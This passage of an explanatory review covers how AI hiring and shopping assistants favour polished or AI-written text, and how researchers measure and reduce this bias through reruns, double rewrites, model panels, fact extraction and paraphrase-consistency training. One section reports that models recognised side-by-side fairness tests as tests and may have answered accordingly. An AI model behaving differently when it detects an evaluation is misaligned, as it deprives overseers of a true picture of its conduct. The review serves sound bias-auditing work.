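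All six models date from 2024 and were small, with roughly two to eight billion parameters. Castleman and colleagues found that larger and newer models were usually better at picking the stronger applicant, so the figures shouldn't be applied to current frontier models. Chen and Xiao also don't report how often the models gave the same résumé a different score the second time.

### How the form of the decision changes the result

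The same model can look stable or unstable depending on the kind of answer it gives. Roy and colleagues removed one required qualification from a résumé and recorded whether the model's average judgement fell. They asked each question 20 times. The table gives the percentage of the 14 jobs for which the average fell.

| Model | Yes or no | Grade from 1 to 5 | Score from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
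| MiniMax-M3 | 7% | 64% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50% | 93% | 79% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0% | 43% | 79% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71% | 79% | 100% |

A yes-or-no screener will often keep its decision when the style changes, but it may also do so when the applicant loses a required skill, so a low flip rate is weak evidence of neutrality. The advantage of the 0–100 score is probably somewhat smaller than it looks, because even a slight fall in the average counts, and a score that drifts at random would fall in about half the jobs.

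Adding a preferred qualification produced an even larger contrast. GPT-OSS-120B's average score rose in 93% of the jobs, but its yes-or-no decisions didn't improve in any of them. This may be partly because a résumé that already passes every time can't do better.

With a checklist, the model marks whether each qualification is present. All four models reliably detected the added qualifications, but they were less reliable at detecting when three required ones were missing, with rates from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A person can at least see where the error occurred by comparing the model's checklist with the résumé.

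Comparing applicants directly adds position bias. Roy and colleagues found that models were more likely to choose the strongest of four applicants the later that applicant appeared in the list. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found the opposite tendency in five other recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. These models ranked an applicant about a tenth of a place higher out of four when that applicant was listed first. Because the direction of the bias varies, auditors can't correct for it with a figure from another study.

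Another problem with side-by-side tests is that models can recognise them. Vohra and Ravikiran gave the models four copies of the same application under different names, and allowed ties. The models ranked all four as equal every time, and did the same when the copies differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. When the researchers later asked what the request had been for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. They may have tied the applications because they recognised a test, or just because the content was identical. We can't tell which from this experiment, so it is weak evidence of how the models treat names in ordinary use.

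Vohra and Ravikiran therefore also used rankings in which the applicants differed in quality, and the models almost never said unprompted that these requests were tests. Across the whole set, each racial group appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each position, so a preference for one group would still show up on average. A test of style could balance plain and polished résumés in the same way. The researchers also planted artificial differences of known size in some rankings to check whether their analysis would find them. It recovered a planted effect of 0.50 as 0.48, but couldn't clearly distinguish an effect of 0.10 from zero.

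### Subtracting reruns and counting direction

Models sometimes give different answers to the same question. Setting a model's "temperature" to zero, which makes it pick the most probable fragment of text every time, doesn't fully remove this variation. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the same 50 pairs of answers ten times at temperature zero. On average, 6.4% of the verdicts differed between runs. The model gave the same verdict every time on 40 of the pairs, and nearly all the variation came from close calls. Equal-substance pairs are close calls by design, so verdicts on them are likely to be especially unstable.

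Some of the flips after a change of style would therefore have happened anyway. Weng and colleagues subtract them:

excess flip rate = flip rate after the rewrite − flip rate on an identical rerun

The correction can change which model looks best. GPT-5.4-mini changed 7% to 9% of its verdicts after each kind of rewording, but it also changed 6.8% when rerun with nothing changed, so its excess flip rate was 1.1%. Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never changed its verdict on a rerun, so the rewording caused nearly all its flips, and its excess flip rate was 3.6%.

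To apply this to style, suppose an assistant chooses between two applicants in each of 1,000 comparisons, with both résumés in plain prose. An AI then polishes one résumé in each pair without changing its facts, and the assistant chooses again. Its decision flips in 296 comparisons. When the assistant sees the original plain pairs a second time, 120 decisions flip.

excess instability = 29.6% − 12.0% = 17.6 percentage points

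This number still doesn't show which way the assistant switched. For example, it might have switched to the applicant with the polished résumé in 200 of the 296 flips and away from that applicant in the other 96.

net shift = (200 − 96) / 1,000 = 10.4 percentage points

If the applicants whose résumés were later polished won 500 of the original comparisons, they would now win 604. The net shift doesn't need correcting for decisions that change when an identical pair is rerun, because those changes are equally likely in either direction. They cancel out on average, though they add some noise to any single test.

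The net shift measures how much polish helps an applicant, which matters most for fairness between people who use AI and people who don't. The excess instability also includes changes that cancel out in the net shift. If 148 decisions had moved each way, the net shift would be zero, but the excess would still be 17.6 points. This kind of cancellation might happen if the assistant favours polish for sales jobs and penalises it for nursing jobs, so the net shift is worth calculating separately for each kind of job.

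Neither number measures whether the decisions got better or worse. Measuring that requires pairs in which one applicant is known to be better, with the stronger résumé polished in some pairs and the weaker one in others. If the assistant picks the better applicant less often when the weaker one's résumé is polished, presentation is overriding substance.

The subtraction can also make an inconsistent judge look steady. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) reworded the instructions to 25 AI judges and compared the effect with that of a rerun. When the task was to rate summaries from 1 to 5, Claude Haiku gave the same rating on 99.8% of identical reruns and 79.2% of reworded requests, a drop of 20.6 points. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the same rating on only 67.0% of reruns and 61.6% of reworded requests, a drop of 5.4 points. DeepSeek looks steadier by this measure only because its agreement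 on reruns was already much lower.

Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret the difference when a judge agrees with itself on fewer than 90% of reruns. The assistant in the invented example agreed with itself on 88%, so by their rule the 17.6 points would be too unreliable to use. A rough calculation shows the size of the problem. Suppose that polish on its own would reverse a share q of the decisions, and that random variation independently reverses 12%. Some decisions are then reversed twice and end up where they started:

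0.296 = q × 0.88 + (1 − q) × 0.12, so q ≈ 0.23.

Under these assumptions, polish affects about 23% of the decisions, and the simple subtraction misses about a quarter of them.

The better solution is to reduce the random variation before testing, for example by asking each question several times and taking the majority answer. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the judges needed an average of 11 repetitions before the majority answer had a 95% chance of matching the majority over 50. An employer whose screener will read each résumé only once should also report the figures for single answers, because each applicant will be judged on a single answer.

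### When a rewrite changes more than intended

A model that polishes a résumé may also correct its spelling, shorten it or move the dates, and any of these changes could explain a higher score. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) developed a way to cancel some of these side effects. They designed it for reward models, but it works for any assistant that scores text.

They use film reviews to demonstrate the problem. To test whether starting a review with a vowel changed a reward model's score, which it should not, they added typos only to the reviews that began with a vowel. GPT-4o then rewrote each review to begin with the other kind of letter, with instructions to change nothing else, but it also corrected the typos. One review scored −7.6 with its typos and −5.6 after the rewrite. Someone who simply compared the two scores would conclude that starting with a vowel lowers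 the score by two points.

Reber and colleagues solved this by asking GPT-4o to rewrite the first rewrite so that the review began with a vowel again. The new version also scored −5.6. Neither rewrite had typos, so comparing their scores gives the correct answer, zero.

In general, let R(y) be the score of text y, and let Re(y, w) be a rewrite of y that has the style in question if w = 1 and lacks it if w = 0. Each text then gives one estimate of the effect of the style:

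- If y lacks the style: δ = R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))
- If y has the style: δ = R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

The estimated effect is the average of δ over all texts. Computing δ for a plain résumé means polishing it, making the polished version plain again, and comparing these two rewrites. The original résumé isn't part of the comparison.

As the researchers added typos to more of the words, the simple before-and-after estimate moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it. Several real reward models appeared to strongly prefer long answers when the researchers just compared the average scores of long and short ones. The effect was much smaller with double rewrites, which suggests that the longer answers were often better in other ways. Both rounds of rewriting cost only about $60 for 25,000 film reviews.

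The cancellation depends on two assumptions. The first is that the side effects are the same whichever direction the rewrite goes. Correcting typos meets this condition if the model does it both when it makes a text more polished and when it makes it less so. Dropping details may violate it. If a model tends to leave out achievements when it makes a résumé plainer, the plain version will have fewer facts, and the measured effect of style will include the effect of losing them. The second assumption is that the side effects change the score by the same amount whatever the style. This fails if, for example, a screener lowers the score for typos in a polished résumé but not in a plain one.

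Even when both assumptions hold, the errors cancel only on average. A single pair of rewrites can still contain an invented skill, so the method doesn't replace the check on facts. It also estimates only the change in score. A two-point change may flip many decisions or none, depending on how close the applicants' scores are.

Double rewrites have a more basic problem when testing whether an assistant favours text by an AI, because a model has written both of the texts that the assistant compares. Any traces of AI style left in the plain version appear on both sides and cancel out along with the typos, although they are part of what the test is meant to measure. The method therefore suits features such as length, tone and formality, but would probably understate a preference for AI prose as such. Testing that preference requires texts by people, and the fairest way to get them is to have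 people and models write from the same record of facts.

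## Removing style at the moment of decision

An employer whose screener fails such a test usually can't retrain it, because another company owns the model. But the employer controls the instructions, the number of models that judge each applicant, and the text those models read. Changing any of these can reduce the influence of style.

### Telling the assistant to ignore origin

The simplest remedy is an extra instruction in the prompt. Xu and colleagues tested this on three of the models that had favoured their own résumé summaries over people's. They told each model not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI wrote the résumés, and to focus only on "the quality of the content". They separately tried a majority vote, in which two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, judged each pair alongside the main model.

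| Main model | Bias before | Bias with the instruction | Relative cut | Bias with the vote | Relative cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 26% | 30% | 63% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 79% | 30% | 62% | 23% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 17% | 29% | 60% |

The paper's introduction gives the range of these cuts as 17% to 63%, which leaves out the 71% cut for Llama. With the instruction, GPT-4o picked its own summary about 80% of the time, down from 91%, and Llama picked its own 65% of the time, down from about 90%.

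The instruction is easy to add, but a model that mistakes AI phrasing for quality can follow it exactly and still pick the same summary. An employer could instead list the facts that matter for the job and let the screener declare a tie, which Xu and colleagues' prompt did not.

The November 2026 PNAS paper *Automating inequality?* tested a similar request on gender bias in AI-written résumés and in how models score them. Asking for neutrality left much of the bias in place, according to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026). Commenting on the paper in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), AI professor Carlos Carrasco Farré puts the original gap at about 2.7% of the score in the most segregated occupations. Asking the models to favour women moved scores by more than 20%. An employer who tells a screener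 to make allowances for people who don't use AI could likewise create a penalty for AI prose much larger than the original advantage.

### Voting among several models

The vote reduced the bias more than the instruction did, but it may have done so mostly by adding noise. Suppose the main model picks the AI's summary with probability p, and each small model picks at random. If the main model picks the AI's summary, at least one small model agrees three times out of four. If it picks the person's, both small models outvote it one time in four. So

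P(AI's summary wins) = ¾p + ¼(1 − p) = ¼ + ½p.

GPT-4o chose the AI's summary 91% of the time, a bias of 82%. With two random voters added, the AI's summary would win 70.5% of the votes, and the bias would fall by half to 41%. The real panel reduced the bias to 30%. Random voters can also achieve that if they share a position bias, since two models that always choose the same slot outvote the main model whenever it disagrees with them.

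Random votes dilute good judgement as much as bias. A screener that picks the better applicant 90% of the time would do so only 70% of the time on such a panel. Xu and colleagues don't report how either remedy affected the choice between a stronger and a weaker applicant, so the remedies may have lowered bias but also made that choice much less accurate.

A panel of capable models avoids that problem. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) recommend a vote among judges that rarely change their answer when the order of the options changes, and advise against using a model to judge its own output. A vote should work against a preference that each model has only for itself, but it strengthens a preference that the models share. In the experiment by Laurito and colleagues, models chose the AI-described product 89% of the time on average when GPT-4 wrote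 the descriptions. If three models each chose it at that rate and decided independently, the majority would choose it 97% of the time.

### Disguising the author with small changes

Mahbub and Feng tried to stop judges from recognising their own text. They used QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test with passages of about 4,200 words and multiple-choice questions with known answers. Each model chose an answer and explained it. A judge then saw the passage, the question and two models' answers, one of them usually its own, and picked the better one. The researchers kept only pairs with one right and one wrong answer, and only decisions that stayed the same when the two answers were shown in the opposite order.

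Another model, Llama-3.3-70B, then replaced two words in the judge's own explanation with synonyms. This reduced harmful self-preference in the five main judges, meaning they chose their own wrong answers less often. Four other models showed the same pattern.

| Judge | Chose the rival's right answer, before | After | Identified its own text, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 27% | 34% | 8% | 7% |
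| Kimi K2 | 29% | 32% | 67% | 66% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28% | 31% | 76% | 73% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 61% | 64% | 46% | 43% |

Any effect from a change of only two words is notable, but most of the harmful preference remained. Three of these judges still chose their own wrong answer about two thirds of the time.

The role of recognition is also uncertain. In the main experiment, judges that labeled an answer as their own tended to prefer it, with a correlation of 0.63 in the harmful cases. But a model asked which answer it wrote might pick the one it agrees with, which would produce the same correlation. Mistral-Small's results are also hard to explain by recognition, because it identified its own text only 8% of the time but chose its own wrong answer in 73% of the harmful cases.

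Lower quality doesn't seem to explain the effect of the synonyms. Thirty people compared 500 explanations before and after the change and found no difference in quality. The judges also reacted more strongly to the change in their own answers than in other models' answers. Any loss of accuracy was small and varied by judge. Across all pairs, including those in which the judge's own answer was right, accuracy rose for six of nine judges but fell by 2.8% for DeepSeek-V3.

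An employer would find this method hard to use because it requires knowing which text the judge's model wrote. An employer who didn't know this would have to alter every application, and Mahbub and Feng did not test altering both texts.

The researchers had similar results with computer programs. It is much easier to check that a rewrite keeps the substance of a program than of a résumé, because a program can be run on test cases. A model restyled the judge's own faulty programs, and the researchers discarded the 2% whose output changed on the test cases. Llama-3.3-70B then made better choices against five of six rival models, and Llama-3.1-70B did so against three. Neither did better or worse against the rest.

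### Why the preference came back

Harmful self-preference increased when Mahbub and Feng tried to remove the whole difference in style, which they had expected to help more than changing two words. They had each judge paraphrase its rival's answer so that both answers would sound like the judge, but judges then identified their own answers more often than before.

Mahbub and Feng think that once style no longer separates the answers, the judge favors the one it agrees with. A judge that chose answer B when it took the test still believes B is right, so it picks the text that argues for B. Removing this tendency completely would mean separating a judge's decisions from its beliefs about what is correct, which they consider impossible.

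They also set the two influences against each other by pairing each answer with an explanation from the other model. The three stronger judges were more likely to accept the rival's correct answer when they had written the explanation for it themselves. Mahbub and Feng attribute this to familiar style, though a model's own explanation probably also contains the kind of argument that convinces it.

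This interpretation doesn't directly apply to equal-substance pairs. Every pair in the reading test had one right answer and one wrong answer, so the two always disagreed. Two descriptions of the same toaster contain no conflicting conclusions for a judge to choose between, so removing the difference in style should leave little reason to prefer either. The synonym result is probably a better guide for these pairs, although the experiment didn't include any.

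Agreement could still matter if the texts express different attitudes alongside the same facts, as in the résumés by Mao and colleagues that praised or questioned AI. When the facts differ, the principal wants the judge to decide based on its beliefs about them. A judge that prefers an applicant because it thinks a nursing degree matters more than a sales record is doing its job, even if it is sometimes wrong.

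The judge paraphrased only the rival's answer, which may also have put that answer at a disadvantage by blurring some of its details.

### Rewriting every option into one style

*Beyond the Surface* avoids this imbalance by having a third model rewrite both answers. It also measures self-preference differently, by comparing a judge with a panel of three other models whose majority verdict serves as the "gold" judgment:

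DBG score = E[σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)].

Here δ is the difference in quality between the judge's own answer and the rival's, b is the judge's bias towards its own answer, σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry model, and E is the average over all questions. In practice, the score is how often the judge picks its own answer minus how often the panel picks that answer. For example, Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answers over Llama-3.1-70B's 52.3% of the time, while the panel picked Qwen's 54.5% of the time. Qwen's score was therefore −2.2 percentage points, so if anything it slightly underrated its own answers. Llama picked Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time, so using Llama as the reference instead of the panel might suggest that Qwen favours its own answers.

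The researchers had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in an "attractive" or a humorous style and removed it from the panel for this test.

| Judge | New style of both answers | DBG score before | DBG score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | Attractive | 3.3% | 1.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Attractive | 18.7% | 7.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Humorous | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Humorous | 8.4% | 5.9% |

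The scores fell by 30% to 61%. This shows that putting both options in a common style can reduce self-preference, even though self-preference increased when the judge paraphrased one of them.

The improvement for the small judges may be partly an artefact. Suppose the panel picks a weak model's answers 20% of the time, and the model chooses at random when it acts as a judge. It picks its own answers 50% of the time, which gives it a DBG score of 30% without any bias towards itself. If a strong rewriter improves the weak model's answers, the panel might pick them 35% of the time, and the score would fall to 15% even though the judge hasn't changed.

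The panel has limits too. It agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 pairs, but two judges with the same overall preferences would agree on about 54 by chance. Because the panel consists of AI models, any liking for AI prose that it shares with the judge cancels out. The score can therefore detect a model's preference for its own writing but not AI–AI bias, so the drop doesn't show that rewriting would help a person competing with an AI writer.

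The check that rewriting preserved the content was also too loose for résumés. The researchers plotted numerical representations of the answers before and after rewriting and found that they largely overlapped. Such a plot can show that the topic stayed the same, but omitting a certificate from a résumé would barely move its point on the plot.

In another experiment, the same researchers tried to make the models more alike. They trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 200,000 conversations. The resulting DBG scores were 2.1% and 1.1%, compared with 6.1% and 7.6% for the developers' own chat versions, which were trained on different data. The paper also gives starting scores of 10.5% and 2.1%, which probably belong to the base models. Two models that write and judge alike should be less likely to favor their own answers over each other's. But this doesn't help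 a person who writes like neither model, and it requires training, which most employers can't do.

An employer that rewrites every application in the same style needs one extra model call per applicant and a check that the facts didn't change. When writing is part of the job, the rewrite also removes evidence of how well the applicant writes. A plain, factual target style is safer than an attractive one, which encourages the rewriting model to exaggerate.

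### What an AI rewriter adds

A rewriter can remove one signal and introduce another. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) showed this with German résumés. They took 30 real jobseekers' profiles that contained no names, ages or genders, and combined each with 40 invented names, half male and half female, so the inputs for each profile differed only in the name. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and several Qwen models then wrote a résumé for each combination.

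The researchers then deleted the names and personal details and neutralised gendered job titles, for example changing *Beraterin* (a female consultant) to *Berater*. They trained a simple classifier on the remaining words and tested it on profiles it had not seen. It identified the gender of the deleted name 82.5% of the time for GPT-4o-mini, 87.7% for Gemini and 67.0% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 50% for guessing.

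It needed very few words. All three models used *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a specialist, more often for women. For men, GPT-4o-mini more often used *Fachmann*, and Gemini more often used *Profi*. *Fachmann* and *Fachfrau* had already become a single neutral form, so the clue was the choice of word, not its ending. Whether a name was German or Turkish made almost no detectable difference.

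English résumés show a similar effect. In the PNAS study, six models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, with the gender in each prompt assigned at random. Bot Mutiny reports that a classifier identified the assigned gender with 81% accuracy after the researchers removed direct references to gender.

Leininger and colleagues stress that a trace of gender does not prove discrimination, because a screener may ignore it. But an employer who adopts a rewriter to make screening fairer could be giving the screener a clue about gender that the applicant never wrote.

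The facts can change as well. In a study published in *Nature* in October 2025, ChatGPT wrote nearly 40,000 résumés. Walsh reports for the University of California that, on average, it made the women 1.6 years younger than the men and gave them less work experience. According to Stanford (2025), these differences arose even when ChatGPT started with the same information.

In all three studies, the models wrote new résumés and had to invent missing details. A rewriter that starts from a complete application has less to invent, and the PNAS researchers found that giving more specific education and experience reduced some of the effects on the text. Leininger and colleagues suggest leaving names out of the prompt. The employer can also remove anything else that reveals who the applicant is before passing the text to the rewriter.

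An employer could also use a classifier like theirs to test whether rewriting hides provenance. The employer would rewrite a set of human and AI texts that state the same facts, then train the classifier to tell whether a human or an AI wrote each one. If it does no better than guessing, the rewriter has removed at least the traces that such a classifier can detect. If it reaches 80% accuracy, the screener could be using the same traces.

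### Extracting facts before judging

The most thorough remedy is to hide the prose from the judge. One model reads each application and fills in a fixed form with entries such as years in the role, qualifications, languages and measured results, and the judge sees only the forms.

In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the human and AI versions of each résumé differed only in the summary. A judge that received a form based on the other sections would therefore have seen no difference between the two versions. The form would also have listed any degree that the applicant's own summary left out.

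The form also puts a limit on how much style can matter. Write E(x) for the form extracted from text x, and J for a fixed rule that scores forms. If x′ is a polished version of x, then

E(x) = E(x′) implies J(E(x)) = J(E(x′)).

Polishing an applicant's text can change a decision only by changing the form. If it changes the form in 5% of cases, it can flip at most 5% of that applicant's comparisons. This limit holds exactly if J is deterministic, like a spreadsheet formula, but a language model used as J adds some random variation.

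The extractor is the weak point because it is a language model that reads the original prose. It may record "drove sales growth" as leadership and "helped to increase sales" as support, even when both applicants did the same work. Free-text entries can also preserve the original style. Leininger and colleagues' résumés followed a fixed layout, but it included a profile description and a cover-letter excerpt that the models wrote freely, and the overall text still revealed gender. Entries limited to a number, a date, or a yes or no leave much less room for style. The extractor can also copy the sentence that supports each entry so that a person can check it, with the copied sentences hidden from the judge.

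An extractor can treat plain and polished applications alike and still make mistakes. If it misses a licence in both versions of an application, the two forms match, but the applicant gets no credit for the licence. The models that Roy and colleagues tested with a checklist often failed to notice that a required qualification was missing, so an employer has to test the extractor on applications whose correct entries are known.

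The closest parallel in practice is hiding personal details. Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* finds that masking demographic information can reduce unfair treatment by AI systems, but still recommends monitoring outcomes for each group. A form hides much more, including things the employer may want to know. Someone who explains a career change well, or whose best achievement fits none of the fields, can look ordinary on it. A field for "other relevant evidence" would help such applicants, but because it would be free text, the employer would have to restrict it to short factual statements or have a person read it.

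## Augmenting training data so that paraphrases score alike

A fixed form hides the prose from the judge, but the judge still favours polished writing. A developer who controls the judge's training can change that preference. Most of the research concerns reward models, which score a text much as an assistant might score an applicant or a product, so the same methods could work for assistants too.

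### How a reward model learns to like a style

Reward models learn to reward a style when it correlates with quality in the training data. Suppose people compare 100 pairs of answers, each with one polished and one plain answer. They prefer the polished answer in 80 pairs, but only because careful writers also got more facts right. Suppose also that the reward model can detect only polish, and adds w points for it. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, training sets w so that σ(w) = 0.8, which gives w ≈ 1.39. The model then adds 1.39 points for polish, although the labellers cared only about facts.

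A real reward model can also assess the facts, and if it did so perfectly, polish would add no useful information. Because polish is easier to detect than accuracy, the model tends to rely on both.

Augmentation now adds a copy of every pair with the styles swapped, so a better answer that was polished becomes plain, and one that was plain becomes polished. The polished answer wins 80 of the original pairs and 20 of the new ones, which is half of the total. Training then sets σ(w) = 0.5, so w = 0. The facts still predict the winner in every pair, and a more capable model could learn only from them.

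### Counterfactual edits and invariance

*Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) introduced a related method that changes the substance and keeps the rest. The researchers paid crowd workers 65 cents per text to turn negative film reviews into positive ones, or the reverse, without unnecessary changes. In one review, the "worst" scene in a sports film became the "wildest", and the rating rose from 3 stars to 8. The genre was the same in both versions, so it could no longer predict whether a review was positive.

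A small neural network trained on the original reviews classified 79.3% of other original reviews correctly, but only 55.7% of the revised ones. After training on both kinds, it classified 81.7% of the original reviews and 92.0% of the revised ones correctly. Breaking the link with genre did not reduce accuracy on the original reviews, though the network also had more examples to learn from.

Unlike paraphrases, these edits change the correct label. Joshi and He (2021) explain in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* that paraphrases teach a model not to react to changes that don't matter, while label-changing edits correct the opposite fault by teaching it to react to changes that do. An assistant needs to be trained and tested on both.

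Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, defined the goal formally. Let Z be a factor that shouldn't matter, such as whether a person or an AI wrote the text, and let X(z) be the text that would have resulted if Z had the value z. A model f is *counterfactually invariant* to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

For a model that scores applications, this is essentially provenance neutrality. But most texts exist in only one version, so Veitch and colleagues looked for a statistical pattern that an invariant model would produce in ordinary data. The pattern depends on what causes what. An applicant's ability and the choice of writer both shape an application, so an invariant model should give AI-written and human-written applications the same distribution of scores *among equally able applicants*. In some other situations,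 the two groups should have the same distribution overall.

Enforcing the wrong pattern can discard useful information. If applicants who use AI are better qualified on average, forcing their average score to match that of other applicants would hide a real difference. Pairs of paraphrases avoid this problem because both versions describe the same applicant.

### Models learn only the edits they see

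Joshi and He found a serious limit to counterfactual augmentation. The task was to judge whether one sentence followed from another. They trained each model on examples that people had edited in only one way, such as by inserting words, and tested it on other kinds of edit.

The model trained on insertions classified 79.3% of new insertions correctly, compared with 74.9% for a model trained on the same number of ordinary examples. On edits that added or removed a negation, its accuracy was only 55.0%, compared with 69.3% for the other model. Training on edited examples makes a model rely more on the features the edits change and less on other relevant features. In a simplified mathematical version of the problem, Joshi and He show that editing only some of the relevant features is worse than no augmentation if the edited features carry less than about 77% of the useful signal.

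A hiring model trained on data whose edits change only years of experience might learn to neglect qualifications. Similarly, a reward model trained only on longer and shorter paraphrases of each text may learn to ignore length but still reward a confident tone.

Joshi and He's models became more accurate on unfamiliar data when the training set included more kinds of edit, with the number of examples held fixed. But edits can also create new shortcuts. The workers who wrote the edits often made a statement false by adding a word such as "not", so models trained on those edits relied more on such words. On a test designed to expose this reliance, accuracy fell from 57.5% to 49.6%.

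*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) responds to this limit by aiming its edits at specific biases of preference models. This makes good use of a small dataset, but someone has to identify each bias first.

### Penalising a difference between paraphrases

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, tested whether reward models keep their rankings when the wording changes. They took RewardBench, a standard test in which each question has a better and a worse answer, and applied 28 kinds of change, including paraphrases, typing errors and extra quotation marks.

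Leading reward models often changed their rankings. In RewardBench's mathematics questions, the better answer always boxes its result, while the worse one always puts it under the heading "Answer". Swapping the two formats reduced one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%, so part of its apparent skill at mathematics came from recognising the format.

Wu and colleagues then trained a more stable reward model on conversations that people had rated. They had Llama-3-70B paraphrase every answer, and minimised the following loss, averaged over the dataset:

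(RM(x, y) − s)² + α(RM(x, y) − RM(x, ỹ))²

Here x is the question, y the original answer, ỹ its paraphrase, s the human rating and RM the reward model's score. The first term pulls the original's score towards the human rating. The second penalises any difference between the scores of the original and the paraphrase. The weight of this penalty is α, which was 10 in the main experiments.

A simpler method treats each paraphrase as another rated example:

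(RM(x, y) − s)² + (RM(x, ỹ) − s)²

Suppose the human rating is 3. One reward model gives the original 2.6 and the paraphrase 3.4, while another gives both 3.4.

| Original | Paraphrase | Loss with the paraphrase as an extra example | Loss with the consistency penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 3.4 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 | 0.16 + 10 × 0.64 = 6.56 |
| 3.4 | 3.4 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 | 0.16 + 0 = 0.16 |

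The simpler loss is the same for both models. The consistency penalty is much lower for the second, whose scores are slightly too high but don't depend on the wording. If a model could match every human rating exactly, both losses would be zero and the choice wouldn't matter. Human ratings are too noisy for that, so the choice determines which kind of error training penalises less.

The penalty reduced the loss of accuracy in all four parts of the test.

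| Test | Training | Accuracy on original texts | Accuracy on changed texts | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Ordinary | 93.6% | 78.3% | 15.3 |
| Chat | Extra examples | 93.0% | 80.8% | 12.2 |
| Chat | Consistency penalty | 90.5% | 82.6% | 7.9 |
| Hard chat | Ordinary | 70.6% | 54.1% | 16.6 |
| Hard chat | Extra examples | 67.5% | 54.6% | 12.9 |
| Hard chat | Consistency penalty | 66.4% | 57.7% | 8.7 |
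| Safety | Ordinary | 84.6% | 75.3% | 9.2 |
| Safety | Extra examples | 79.8% | 72.6% | 7.2 |
| Safety | Consistency penalty | 78.9% | 73.1% | 5.8 |
| Reasoning | Ordinary | 86.6% | 65.9% | 20.7 |
| Reasoning | Extra examples | 85.2% | 67.0% | 18.2 |
| Reasoning | Consistency penalty | 84.9% | 69.1% | 15.8 |

The drop alone can mislead, because it also shrinks when a model gets worse at judging the original texts. On chat, the penalty reduced the drop by 7.4 points, of which 4.3 came from higher accuracy on the changed texts and 3.1 from lower accuracy on the originals. On safety, the model with the penalty had a smaller drop but was less accurate than the ordinary model on both kinds of text. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because the training conversations included no explicit safety examples. But the conversations included no explicit coding or arithmetic either, and accuracy on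 changed reasoning texts still rose by 3.2 points.

Training on paraphrases also helped with very different changes, such as distracting text before the question. Strangely, it sometimes helped more with those than with paraphrases. On hard chat, the drop from paraphrasing shrank only from 6.6 to 6.4 points, while the average drop from the other changes shrank from 17.1 to 8.9.

The more stable reward model also led to somewhat better answers. Wu and colleagues had a language model write 64 answers to each question and used the reward model to choose one. In a separate test, they trained the language model on the chosen answers. Answers obtained with the penalty won up to 59% of comparisons with those obtained from an ordinary reward model, and between 52% and 58% when the researchers compared only answers of nearly equal length. Llama-3-70B, which had also written the training paraphrases,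 judged the comparisons, and no people checked its judgments.

### What the lost accuracy means

On the original chat questions, the penalty lowered accuracy from 93.6% to 90.5%. Some of that loss may be harmless. If the ordinary model got some questions right by using shortcuts like the answer format, a model that gave up those shortcuts should score lower even if its judgement is just as good. Wu and colleagues therefore consider accuracy on the changed texts a better guide to quality.

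But if a paraphrase drops a relevant fact, a consistency penalty teaches the model to ignore that fact, and a larger α strengthens the effect. The researchers made only small manual checks that the paraphrases kept their meaning. A paraphrase can also be harder to follow than the original, and clarity matters for some purposes.

The published results don't show how much of the loss came from each cause. An employer could find out by testing the model on pairs in which polish is equally common among the stronger and the weaker applicants. Favoring polish doesn't improve accuracy on such pairs, so any accuracy lost there means the model has become worse at judging the applicants themselves.

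### A dataset for options in different styles

Most of the changes in reWordBench apply to both answers, so a model that gives extra points to a particular style can still pass, as in Chen and Xiao's test. A hiring or shopping assistant usually has to compare options written in different styles, and those extra points could decide the result.

The consistency penalty compares each text with its own paraphrase, so it could correct this bias if the paraphrases differed in style. But Wu and colleagues told Llama to paraphrase "while maintaining the style". Their reward model was therefore never trained to give a plain answer and a polished version of it the same score.

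In a suitable dataset, as in the fairest tests, people and several AI models would describe applicants or products from the same records of facts. For two applicants of unequal quality, the dataset would include every combination of styles, always with the stronger applicant as the preferred choice. Pairs in which the weaker applicant has the more polished text are especially important, because favoring polish in those pairs leads to the wrong choice. Two descriptions of the same applicant would count as a tie. Given Joshi and He's results, the differences between applicants should also cover many qualities and include both small and large gaps.

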